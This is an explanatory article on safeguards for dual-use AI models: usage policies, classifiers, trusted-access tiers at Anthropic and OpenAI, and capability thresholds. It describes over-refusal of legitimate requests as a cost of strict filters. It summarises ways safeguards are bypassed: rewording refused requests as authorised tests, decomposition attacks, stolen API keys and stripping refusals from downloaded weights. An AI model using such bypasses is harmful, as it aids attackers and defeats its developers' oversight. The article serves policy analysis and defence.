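# Safeguards on the use of dual-use AI: access rules, monitoring, organisational review and user controls

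## Why the same AI capability can help or harm

Safeguards on dual-use AI are the rules, checks and technical controls that companies and governments apply to AI models whose abilities have both legitimate and harmful uses. They include written rules on permitted use, identity checks, automatic filters, human review and account suspensions. Most current safeguards apply to large language models, which power chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, and to agents, which are language models that can also run programs and work through long tasks on their own. Developers have taken these safeguards furthest in cybersecurity, but biology and military use pose the same problem with different materials and stakes.

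A *dual-use capability* is an ability that can be used to help or to harm. The usual example is finding and testing software flaws, which are mistakes that let someone make a program do something its owner never intended. To test a flaw, the finder writes an input that triggers it, proving that it is real. AI models can now do both, and the technical work looks much the same whether the user owns the software, has a contract to attack it, or plans to blackmail the company that runs it.

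### The owner, the hired tester and the extortionist

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has used AI to find flaws in its own code. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how its engineers ran copies of an agent in parallel, each on a single file, using a model from the AI company Anthropic. They told each agent that its part of the code had a bug, and asked it to find the bug and build a test case. They wanted test cases because earlier AI bug reports had often looked plausible but turned out to be wrong, and people had to spend time dismissing them. Firefox 150 shipped with fixes for 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found, 180 of them in a severity class for flaws that ordinary browsing can trigger. Mozilla adds that an attacker usually has to chain several such bugs to take over the browser. Even so, a working test case would give an attacker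 a good starting point.

A penetration tester does the same search on somebody else's system, under a contract that permits it. This work, which overlaps with red teaming, goes further than the owner's. The tester breaks in, widens the access and moves from machine to machine, as a criminal would. Only the permission makes this legal, and the model cannot reliably check it. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user tells Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that they are a Wikipedia security engineer and asks it to test the site's new login system. The agent refuses, which is correct because the user is an impostor. But a real Wikipedia engineer could have typed the same words and would presumably have been refused too.

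Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. The attacker exploited a flaw in a software vendor's web pages and then, with Claude's help, built tools for bulk export and took data from thousands of the vendor's customers. The same person claimed to have collected bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. If that is true, one person both helped and extorted the same companies. Another criminal, who had sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for stolen data, used an open-source penetration-testing platform, a tool made for security testers, against live websites.

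Asking people what they are doing does not separate legitimate users from malicious ones either. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that when a model refused criminals' requests, they reworded them as authorised security tests.

### Requests that the text cannot settle

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, illustrates the problem with a question from biology: "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" Antibodies are molecules the immune system uses to latch on to a virus. A vaccine designer needs the answer to build a vaccine around those features. Someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system needs the same answer to know which features to change, and could ask for it in exactly the same words.

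This is a *grey-zone request*, one whose harmfulness depends on who makes it and why, not on its wording. Many requests fall outside the grey zone. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of how models handle biology questions, includes a set of prompts that a model ought to refuse. Each concerns a high-risk biological agent, openly aims to make something more harmful and asks for actionable steps, without mentioning defence, diagnosis or treatment. These criteria work well for building a test but would work less well for screening users' requests, because a user could add a sentence about treatment to avoid a refusal.

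Attackers can also use the grey zone to get around refusals of plainly harmful requests. Wybitul points out that a safety system would refuse to explain how to modify a virus to avoid immune detection, but the same person can split the project into a series of mundane questions, including the one about surface proteins. Researchers call this a decomposition attack.

How much a closer reading of requests could help is disputed. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue that refusals should depend on the technical substance of a request and ignore its stated purpose. In one of their examples, two requests asked for the same actions: search a company's cloud storage for files that look like passwords, download them, then wipe the activity logs. Three leading models refused one request and complied with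 the other, purely because the opening words differed. Judging substance fixes that inconsistency, since defenders rarely have reason to search that broadly and then wipe the logs. It helps less with another of their examples, a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which could be routine maintenance or the first step of a break-in. Their method seems likely to reduce the number of ambiguous cases but not eliminate them, and they suggest user verification as an extension.

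### Over-refusal and under-refusal

A system that has to answer grey-zone requests without knowing the user will sometimes block legitimate requests (*over-refusal*) and sometimes answer harmful ones (*under-refusal*). Strictness alone cannot fix both. A typical filter uses a *classifier*, an automatic system that labels requests or outputs, to score how likely each request is to be misuse, and it blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer picks. Lowering the threshold reduces under-refusal but increases over-refusal, and raising it does the reverse. A better classifier can reduce both errors where harmful and harmless requests differ in their text. But if a vaccine designer and an attacker send the same sentence and the classifier has no other information, both requests get the same score, and no threshold can separate them.

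Anthropic described making this choice when it set the cybersecurity filters for its Claude Fable 5 model. It used a wider "safety margin" than for earlier models, meaning that the classifiers block a larger band of benign and low-risk requests out of caution. The company accepted more false alarms in return for more confidence that harmful requests would not get through. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the same trade-off in detection systems generally.

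How strict is strict enough? Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, offer a way to reason about it, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They multiply two ratios:

- **Value Ratio:** (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- **Targetedness Ratio:** (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

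The higher the product, the stronger the case for the restriction. (Their prose at one point defines the second ratio the other way up, but the formula is the version that fits their argument.)

The formula's product for a whole filter shows whether the filter is worth having, but not whether making it stricter is worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 1,000 is malicious and does 500 units of harm if answered, while each of the other 999 is worth one unit to the person asking. A filter that blocks 90% of malicious requests and 3% of legitimate ones prevents 450 units of harm on average and destroys about 30 units of value. The product is 15, so the filter is well worth having. If the developer tightens it to block 95% of malicious requests and 15% of legitimate ones, the product is still above 3, but the change prevents only 25 more units of harm and destroys about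 120 more units of value. A developer therefore has to assess each increase in strictness as well as the whole filter. With a dangerous pathogen, where one misuse might do vastly more than 500 units of harm, the same increase could be worthwhile.

Reducing both errors at once, refusing legitimate users and helping malicious ones, requires information beyond the text of the request. Wybitul therefore proposes making some answers depend on a user's verified credentials.

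### Who holds the missing information

Several parties are involved in the use of a model, and each has different information about it. The *developer* trains the model and offers access to it. It can see requests and outputs, but may know little about the person typing. A *cloud provider* such as Amazon sells access to the developer's models through its own computing service, so it has its own relationship with the customer. The *customer organisation* is the company, agency or institute that holds the account. It knows who its staff are and what they are supposed to be working on. The *user* is the person who makes the request, either as an employee or alone. Governments are customers too, but they also set the law, can investigate crimes, and issue some of the certificates that a developer might ask to see.

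The hired tester's employer holds the signed contract and the developer sees the request, but nobody compares the two unless one of them shares what it has. The arrangements also depend on how the customer gets access to the model. Anthropic accepts applications to its cybersecurity verification programme from organisations and individuals, but on Amazon Bedrock, one of Amazon's cloud services, the programme is open only to customers with a particular set of enterprise safeguards.

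### The chain from access to harm

An AI capability causes harm only when someone uses it. Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain" in which an actor acquires the capabilities for a misuse, the misuse causes harm, and others respond. For AI models that people reach through an account, it helps to divide the chain into smaller steps: a person gains access, asks for something, gets usable output, acts on it, and is not stopped. Each safeguard works on one or more of these steps, and some steps exist only while the developer keeps the model on computers it controls.

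| Link | Safeguards at this link | If anyone can download the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gains access | Identity checks, access tiers, protection of account keys | Disappear |
| Asks | Usage policy, rules and review inside the customer organisation | A licence can forbid misuse, but the developer sees no requests |
| Gets usable output | Refusals, classifiers that block | The user can remove them |
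| Acts on it | Controls on materials and services outside AI | Remain |
| Is not stopped | Monitoring and account suspension; repaired software, attack detection, police | The developer's monitoring disappears; the rest remains |

A developer can check who a user is before relaxing restrictions. Anthropic's programme, for instance, has separate tiers for defensive work and authorised penetration testing. These checks are vulnerable to theft. Anthropic describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a customer's account. A stolen key gives the thief access and makes the activity look like the rightful owner's.

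The *usage policy*, the developer's written rules on what its models may be used for, applies when a person makes a request. It shows honest users where the limits are and gives the developer grounds to act, though it will not stop a determined criminal by itself. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company may warn a user or slow, limit or end their access. The policy also states that triggering an automatic block does not in itself mean the user has broken a rule, which is important for people whose acceptable requests are refused.

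Those automatic blocks act at the output link. Together with the model's own refusals, they make up the *default safeguards*, which apply to every user who has not been vetted. Trusted access programmes relax some of these safeguards for vetted users.

Acting on an AI model's output often requires resources that no model supplies. A toxin's design is useless to someone who cannot make the toxin, so Anderljung and Hazell give considerable weight to screening by companies that synthesise chemicals to order. This barrier is weaker in cybersecurity, because an AI agent that finds a flaw can often exploit it in the same session.

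The final link covers everything that might still interrupt the harm. Developers can store requests and look for patterns across them, which gives them some chance of catching decomposition attacks that no single request would reveal. The target's own defences, which the developer doesn't control, can also stop an attack. When Mozilla read the logs of its bug-hunting agents, it found many attempts to escape the browser's protective sandbox by a route its engineers had already closed, and all of them failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's strategy paper, combines access restrictions and monitoring with this kind of hardening, which it proposes to do with AI systems.

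Because a harmful attempt must succeed at every step, several imperfect safeguards can together stop most attempts. If each of the five safeguards stopped half of the attempts that reached it, about one attempt in 32 would succeed. But this calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and they may not. Someone with a stolen key, for example, gets past the identity check and also misleads the monitoring.

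### Changing the model itself

Two other approaches change the model itself. Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge, by filtering it out of the training data or by "unlearning" it afterwards, or they can train the model to refuse. Removal affects every user, so if the facts about viral surface proteins are gone, a vaccine designer loses them too. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that a user may be able to restore the missing knowledge through further training or by pasting it into the conversation. Refusal training is more flexible because the model can respond to context, but in ordinary use that context comes from the user, who can invent it. Access rules, monitoring and organisational review can draw on facts that the user did not supply, such as a verified employer or a record of earlier requests. Developers generally combine all of these approaches.

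### When anyone can download the model

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, and the developer can't refuse or suspend their access or see what the copy is doing. Filters that come with the download offer little protection. Anderljung and Hazell report that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by removing a few lines of code. Refusals trained into the model are not much harder to remove. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that a person with access to the weights can undo them cheaply, and the Frontier Model Forum says that training on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough. Filtering out knowledge before release is effective for longer, but someone can still train it back in.

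Anderljung and Hazell recount a 2021 experiment with a drug-discovery program built from public data and software. The program normally penalised toxic molecules, but two researchers reversed the setting so that it rewarded toxicity. In a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 toxins and predicted that some would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. No provider could have blocked the request. Anyone who wanted to use the list would still have had to make the molecules, and international controls on chemical weapons and their ingredients apply to that step.

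Few people own the hardware needed to run the largest downloadable models, so many users rent access from an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers for a fee. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which argues for giving defenders better access to AI than attackers get, concludes that these providers, as well as developers, may have to build controls. They could check identities and scan requests much as a developer does. These checks would not affect users who can run the model themselves or who find a provider with weaker controls. Users blocked from closed models can turn to the same alternatives, and to the extent that they do, safeguards on closed models also achieve less.

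## Deciding which uses to allow, restrict or forbid

A developer whose model can find software flaws still has to decide which requests to refuse. That means breaking the ability into tasks, deciding who may have help with each one, and writing the rules down so that users can follow them and a classifier can apply them. These decisions mostly depend on how severe the harm could be, how much of the demand is legitimate, how much the model adds to what people can get elsewhere, and whether the developer could catch misuse afterwards.

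### Weighing a task

The severity of potential harm can outweigh all other considerations. In its list of cybersecurity uses for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic forbids help with hiding from security software because of the potential for harm and how often the technique appears in real attacks, although it acknowledges that defenders regularly use it. Anthropic was even stricter with biology, launching the model with filters that blocked almost all biology queries because misuse could be catastrophic, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

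A high share of legitimate use is usually a reason not to ban an activity. Penetration testing is a profession, so a ban on developing exploits (working attacks on a flaw) would affect many honest users. A ban on developing ransomware would affect very few, because hardly anyone has an honest reason to need working ransomware.

Another consideration is *uplift*, which is how much the model increases a person's chance of success. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws only when other widely available models cannot find them. It also uses uplift to rate jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic would rate a jailbreak as serious if it had let a model discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in logging software, in December 2021, before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

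METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It reports that for one of its biology thresholds, OpenAI compares the model's help with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. A baseline that is updated as new tools appear better shows what a refusal achieves today, since refusing help that a rival's model provides mostly just inconveniences the user. But if every developer measures its models against the others', each release can loosen the rules for the next. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

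Finally, a developer can allow more uses if it can find and stop misusers later. Wybitul would put only an identity check on moderately risky content, mainly to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. Anthropic also limits Amazon Bedrock customers because, as its *Cyber Verification Program* notes, Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags. Later detection is much less useful when the first misuse could be catastrophic.

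These considerations can conflict, and there is no agreed way to combine them. Anderljung and Hazell's formula weighs harm against value, so enough legitimate use can justify a risk. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a stricter rule for whole AI systems. They rate a system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in its field, and its purpose and safety record, then assign the highest tier that any of these indicates. Calling a powerful model educational would not lower its tier. Their rule is therefore harder to game, but it does not count the benefits lost when a system is restricted.

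### Sorting eight security tasks

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, an earlier version of its rules, sorts uses into three groups. The company blocked prohibited uses for everyone, and users could not apply for an exception through the programme. It also blocked "high-risk dual use" by default, but defenders could apply to have that block lifted. It allowed everything else. The list for Fable 5 divides this last group into benign uses and "low-risk dual use". Anthropic expects to allow many low-risk dual-use requests, but it still blocks a large fraction of them as part of its safety margin.

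The table applies the Fable 5 categories to eight tasks. The second column is an interpretation, since Anthropic does not give a separate reason for each task.

| Task | Likely deciding factor | Anthropic's category | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixing a known flaw in your own code | Almost all use is defensive | Benign | Open |
| Reading logs to investigate a break-in | Almost all use is defensive | Benign | Open |
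| Listing the services that a company exposes to the internet | Attackers do it too, but common tools already can | Low-risk dual use | Open, with many blocks |
| Finding flaws that other models also find | Little uplift | Low-risk dual use | Open, with many blocks |
| Finding complex flaws that other models miss | High uplift | High-risk dual use | Restricted |
| Turning a flaw into a working exploit | Routine for testers, but an attacker could use the result directly | High-risk dual use | Restricted |
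| Testing a power grid's control systems | Legitimate, but very severe if misused | High-risk dual use | Restricted, strictest tier |
| Writing ransomware | Severe harm, almost no legitimate use | Prohibited | Forbidden |

"Restricted" here means that vetted users can get help, but not necessarily from the same product. Anthropic's access tiers cover its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards on Fable, the version for general use.

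The limits in Anthropic's usage policy differ from those the classifiers enforce. The policy bans finding or exploiting flaws without the system owner's authorisation, and exempts people who own the system, have permission to test it, or are working within an authorised bug bounty programme. A hired tester can therefore comply with the policy and still be blocked by default. In biology, the policy forbids modifying an agent to make it more lethal or transmissible, with no matching exemption for people with permission. One plausible reason is that the owner of a computer system can consent to an attack on it, but nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a pathogen might infect. The policy also bans work on weapons, including targeting software, although Anthropic may agree different terms with some government customers.

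### Wybitul's proposal

Anthropic's cyber list sorts tasks. Wybitul would sort knowledge, and attach a credential to each category of it. The proposal has four steps.

1. Experts define content categories. Existing biosafety rules typically classify whole organisms or compounds, which is too coarse for deciding what a chatbot may explain. The experts would split work with a dangerous pathogen into components, such as obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and using the specialised equipment, then rate each by how often it serves harmless and harmful ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent, because its schedules list the precursors of controlled chemicals as well as the chemicals themselves.
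2. The developer sets a verification requirement for each category. In Wybitul's example, basic knowledge is free to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR need an identity check, and the question about viral surface proteins needs a biosafety certification. The identity check would cost less than $2 per user, once.
3. A classifier checks which category the model's output falls into, and the system looks up whether the user has the matching credential.
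4. The system responds according to the risk and the classifier's confidence. If the match is clear and the user lacks the credential, the system refuses and names the verification required. If the match is doubtful, it might let the model write the answer but log more and review the answer before the user sees it. Repeat violations could bring tighter limits.

The third step is technically the hardest. Developers already use classifiers that run alongside the model, but these are sometimes less capable than the model they check, and attackers can exploit the gap. Wybitul suggests storing each category's knowledge in its own module inside the model, an alternative that was still theoretical in 2025. A user who used a trick to keep the module off would also lose access to the knowledge in it.

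Wybitul's case for asking users for credentials is strongest as a remedy for over-refusal. If a developer asks for credentials only where it would otherwise have refused, legitimate users gain a way to get those answers and lose nothing. Reducing under-refusal is harder on legitimate users, because the developer has to start requiring credentials for answers that people now get freely.

### How much friction would it cause?

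Wybitul argues that the burden could be small. Even a deliberately crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Wybitul compares this with the roughly 0.5% of queries wrongly refused by Constitutional Classifiers, a filtering system developed at Anthropic.

The 0.85% comes from a dataset of 1 million anonymised Claude conversations, grouped by topic. Wybitul counted topics whose names contained fragments such as "virus", "microb", "cell" or "neuro", after excluding a few misleading words. Many of those topics have nothing to do with pathogens, so the count is probably too high for this sample, though some pathogen questions may fall under unrelated labels such as homework help.

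A bigger problem is that the conversations came only from the Free and Pro plans of Claude's consumer app, and not from business accounts or the programming interface, which drug companies and research institutes are more likely to use. An average over mostly non-biologists is also a poor guide to the burden on a virologist, for whom the gate might cover most of a day's questions.

The share of people affected also differs from the share of queries affected. If 0.85% of conversations triggered the gate and the topics were spread evenly, someone who had 100 conversations would have about a 57% chance of triggering it at least once. Because some people ask about biology often and others never do, the share of users affected would be lower than 57%, but probably still well above 0.85%. Each person would only need to verify once, though.

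The estimate also counts how often a topic comes up, but users are affected by how often a classifier flags it, rightly or wrongly. At launch, when Fable 5's biology filter flagged a request, the system passed it to Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic later rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests passed on by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Users should now see far fewer interruptions on everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. A pathogen filter that behaved like the launch version would have flagged many conversations that weren't about pathogens, perhaps bringing the total closer to the 2.98% of conversations that Wybitul found for biology of any kind.

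This case is an imperfect test of the proposal because Anthropic chose a very broad filter at launch and Fable 5's users had no credentials that would get them past it. After the update, the filter still caught professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, where credentials would help most. Anthropic now runs a verification programme for life scientists. The 0.85% seems a reasonable guess at the burden on ordinary consumers, but a poor guess at the burden on people who would use the gated knowledge.

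### Giving defenders a head start

*Asymmetry by Design* focuses on defenders rather than content. It guides developers in choosing which defenders should get a cybersecurity capability, and in getting it to them before attackers can use something similar. It describes three approaches, from most to least open. Under "Promote Access", a developer makes low-risk capabilities widely available and may subsidise their use. Under "Manage Access", the developer gives riskier capabilities to defenders it has vetted. Under "Deny by Default", only a select few defenders get access. The choice depends on how powerful the capability is, how much everyone else's security depends on the defender, and whether the defender can handle the tool safely.

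Even the strictest approach gives some defenders access, because refusing everyone would leave defenders exposed once attackers stole, built or downloaded a similar model. For the most dangerous capabilities, the proposal includes having the model's owner run simulated attacks as a service, so that clients benefit from the tests without handling the model.

Similarly, Anthropic gave its strongest model to a small group of organisations in April 2026 under Project Glasswing. It widened access in August, partly by putting the model inside its own security product (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

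Wybitul's system would treat everyone with the same credential alike, so the developer would not have to judge whose work matters most. *Asymmetry by Design* requires that judgement, and it tends to favour organisations that already have good security. A small business could be left out of a high-risk release even though criminals attack small businesses too. The proposal partly addresses this by prioritising software suppliers and security firms, whose work protects many others. A developer could also combine the two approaches, using credentials to decide who gets access and a staged release to decide when. The head start helps only if defenders fix their systems before attackers catch up.

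### Capability thresholds

To make these decisions, a developer needs to know what its model can do. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve company safety policies it compared in December 2025.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model is "High" if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. A model is "Critical" if it could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then have those safeguards in place during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human guidance, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it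 can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target on its own.

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, was Critical. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of new test results. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September, making Astra the first OpenAI model at that level.

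The evidence for the label was fairly strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it turned an ordinary user account into full control of a hardened operating system. One browser and one operating system are arguably short of the "many" critical systems in OpenAI's rule, but OpenAI read the rule cautiously and applied the label.

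The designation affected both how OpenAI handled the model internally and how it released it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encrypting saved copies of the model and initially restricting its internal use. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, general users could get help with defensive tasks such as secure code review but not with creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and members of OpenAI's trusted access programme were to get them later. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). In November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for vulnerability research, Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches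 GPT-6 Cyber*.

After a model reaches a threshold, however, its developer must still decide which uses to allow. Reaching the Critical threshold obliged OpenAI to have stronger safeguards, but its staff had to decide to keep code review open and not exploit creation.

### Where the rules go wrong

Some categories are too vague to apply. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without explaining how to measure them. The comparison is harsh for a young industry, and it covers only what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. But vague wording makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a company has kept its promises. The European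 Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers.

Individual tasks can be just as hard to classify. Under Fable 5's rules, whether a search for flaws counts as ordinary or high-uplift depends on which flaw turns up, and neither the user nor the classifier has that information when the search begins. The Fable 5 list classes reverse engineering of malware as a benign use, yet an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warned that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on the generally available models. The rules may have changed between models, but an analyst who read both pages would not know what to expect.

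Sorting tasks one at a time also leaves room for decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a harmful project into separate requests. Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits partly because attackers can sometimes build them from public vulnerability reports or patches. Someone could still use Claude for the permitted search for vulnerabilities, then use another model to write the exploit. To counter such attacks, Wybitul proposes refusing grey-zone requests by default, but concedes that some harmful projects may break down entirely into knowledge that harmless work also needs. Restricting any component that matters to such a project would then also deny it to many legitimate users.

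Rules also lag behind capability. Anthropic (2025) added a section on breaking into computers and networks to its usage policy, effective September 2025. By then it had already released agents that could write code and operate a computer, and in March it had reported malicious uses of Claude. OpenAI went from its first High model in cybersecurity to a possibly Critical one in about six months.

A restriction can also outlast its reason. If a developer restricts a task because no other model can do it, the restriction should end once several can, so somebody has to keep checking what other models can do. All twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates, but Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

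## Verifying users and granting levels of access

When a developer restricts a use without forbidding it, someone has to decide who gets access. Trusted access programmes use *access tiers* for this, each with its own entry conditions and permitted uses. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programmes for cybersecurity and have started them for biology.

### Choosing partners by hand

Anthropic began by choosing the users itself, giving Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing. About 50 organisations took part at first, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that they included some of the largest technology companies. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new group included organisations in power, water and healthcare,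 which the first group had covered thinly. Each new member had to meet security requirements before it got access to the model.

Anthropic looked for partners whose software would cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to allocate a few places, but everyone else had to wait. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations privately lobbied Anthropic for access for two months. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools, far more than a company can choose one by one.

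Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program ran alongside Glasswing and took applications, but it covered only Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic relaunched it with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes the change as a merger of the two programmes.

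### An application to Anthropic

A hypothetical applicant is a five-person penetration-testing firm that registered as a business two years ago. Its testers want Claude to help turn flaws into working exploits, but the default safeguards keep blocking their requests.

One of the firm's administrators applies on behalf of everyone through an online portal. The administrator proves their own identity, gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and describes what the team does and how it would use Claude. The other requirements depend on the tier, and the table summarises the conditions Anthropic set in October 2026.

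| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
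| Identity evidence | Government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie; organisations add their business details | Same as for organisations under Defense | Same as for organisations under Defense |
| Professional evidence | A description of the applicant's security work | Certifications, accreditations, public credits or test reports, depending on the kind of team | Proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of the work that Red Team Access does not allow |
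| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower | None |

The firm needs Red Team Access. An established testing company can qualify with one credential in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. This firm has neither, so it must supply a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with certifications in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's in-house red team must instead document the company's security programme, name the team's leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show some evidence of the team's skill.

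Anthropic prefers evidence it can check without relying on the applicant, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Organisations must also attest to their own security measures, which for the two higher tiers include background checks. An organisation that already qualifies for Defense Access gets that tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of its application. If Anthropic rejects the application, the organisation can reapply after seven days.

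Even with Red Team Access, the firm can't yet use Claude for its clients. Approval covers independent bug bounty research and work on an organisation's own systems. Client work needs a second application, with a target turnaround of about a week. The firm would probably apply as a "managed service", in which its staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. The second application adds a step for the kind of business the tier is for, but it also gives Anthropic a chance to stop an approved firm from reselling the model to people nobody has checked.

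Specialized Access is for a much smaller group, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Anthropic steers most operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, towards Defense Access because their work does not usually involve attacking such systems.

Some activities remain banned in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system so that nobody can use it), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and anything the user says is malicious. Most of these have few honest uses, though companies sometimes hire testers to check whether a website can withstand a flood of traffic. The ban on stated malice will catch only criminals who reveal their intent. The programme also leaves Anthropic's biology safeguards in place, so a verified penetration tester gets no extra help with biological viruses.

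### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing and exploit development, along with models OpenAI trained for security work. Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and protect the account with a physical security key. Red is open only to organisations, with a few exceptions, and they need further approval to use the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber.

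Anthropic offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models in every tier and varies the safeguards, while OpenAI varies both the models and the safeguards. By late 2026 OpenAI had reduced refusals for Blue users on several general models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest, so a verified defender who selects that model under Blue gets the same safeguards as a member of the public.

OpenAI also tells applicants less than Anthropic does about what will qualify them for access. It may ask about an organisation's security capabilities and planned work, and it considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Like Glasswing's criterion, this last one concerns the applicant's usefulness to others as well as their honesty. Anthropic lists the documents it accepts, which makes its process more predictable, but providing them doesn't guarantee approval either.

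### Access for biologists

OpenAI does not let individuals apply for trusted biology access on their own behalf. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the application for using its general models, OpenAI asks for a verifiable identity, an affiliation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Approved purposes range from vaccine development to supervised teaching.

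The organisation must also confirm on the form that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider misuse, and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. Unless it is a legally exempt government body, it also agrees to cover third-party claims arising from improper use of its access. A lone researcher could prove their identity but could hardly meet all of these requirements, which may be one reason for the rule, although OpenAI does not say so.

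Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponisation, according to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. A further level covers GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for life-science research. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that the model was going first to select enterprise customers. OpenAI looks for research with clear public benefit, and its *Request access* form for the model includes a government ID check. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a related effort for vetted partners building defences against biological threats.

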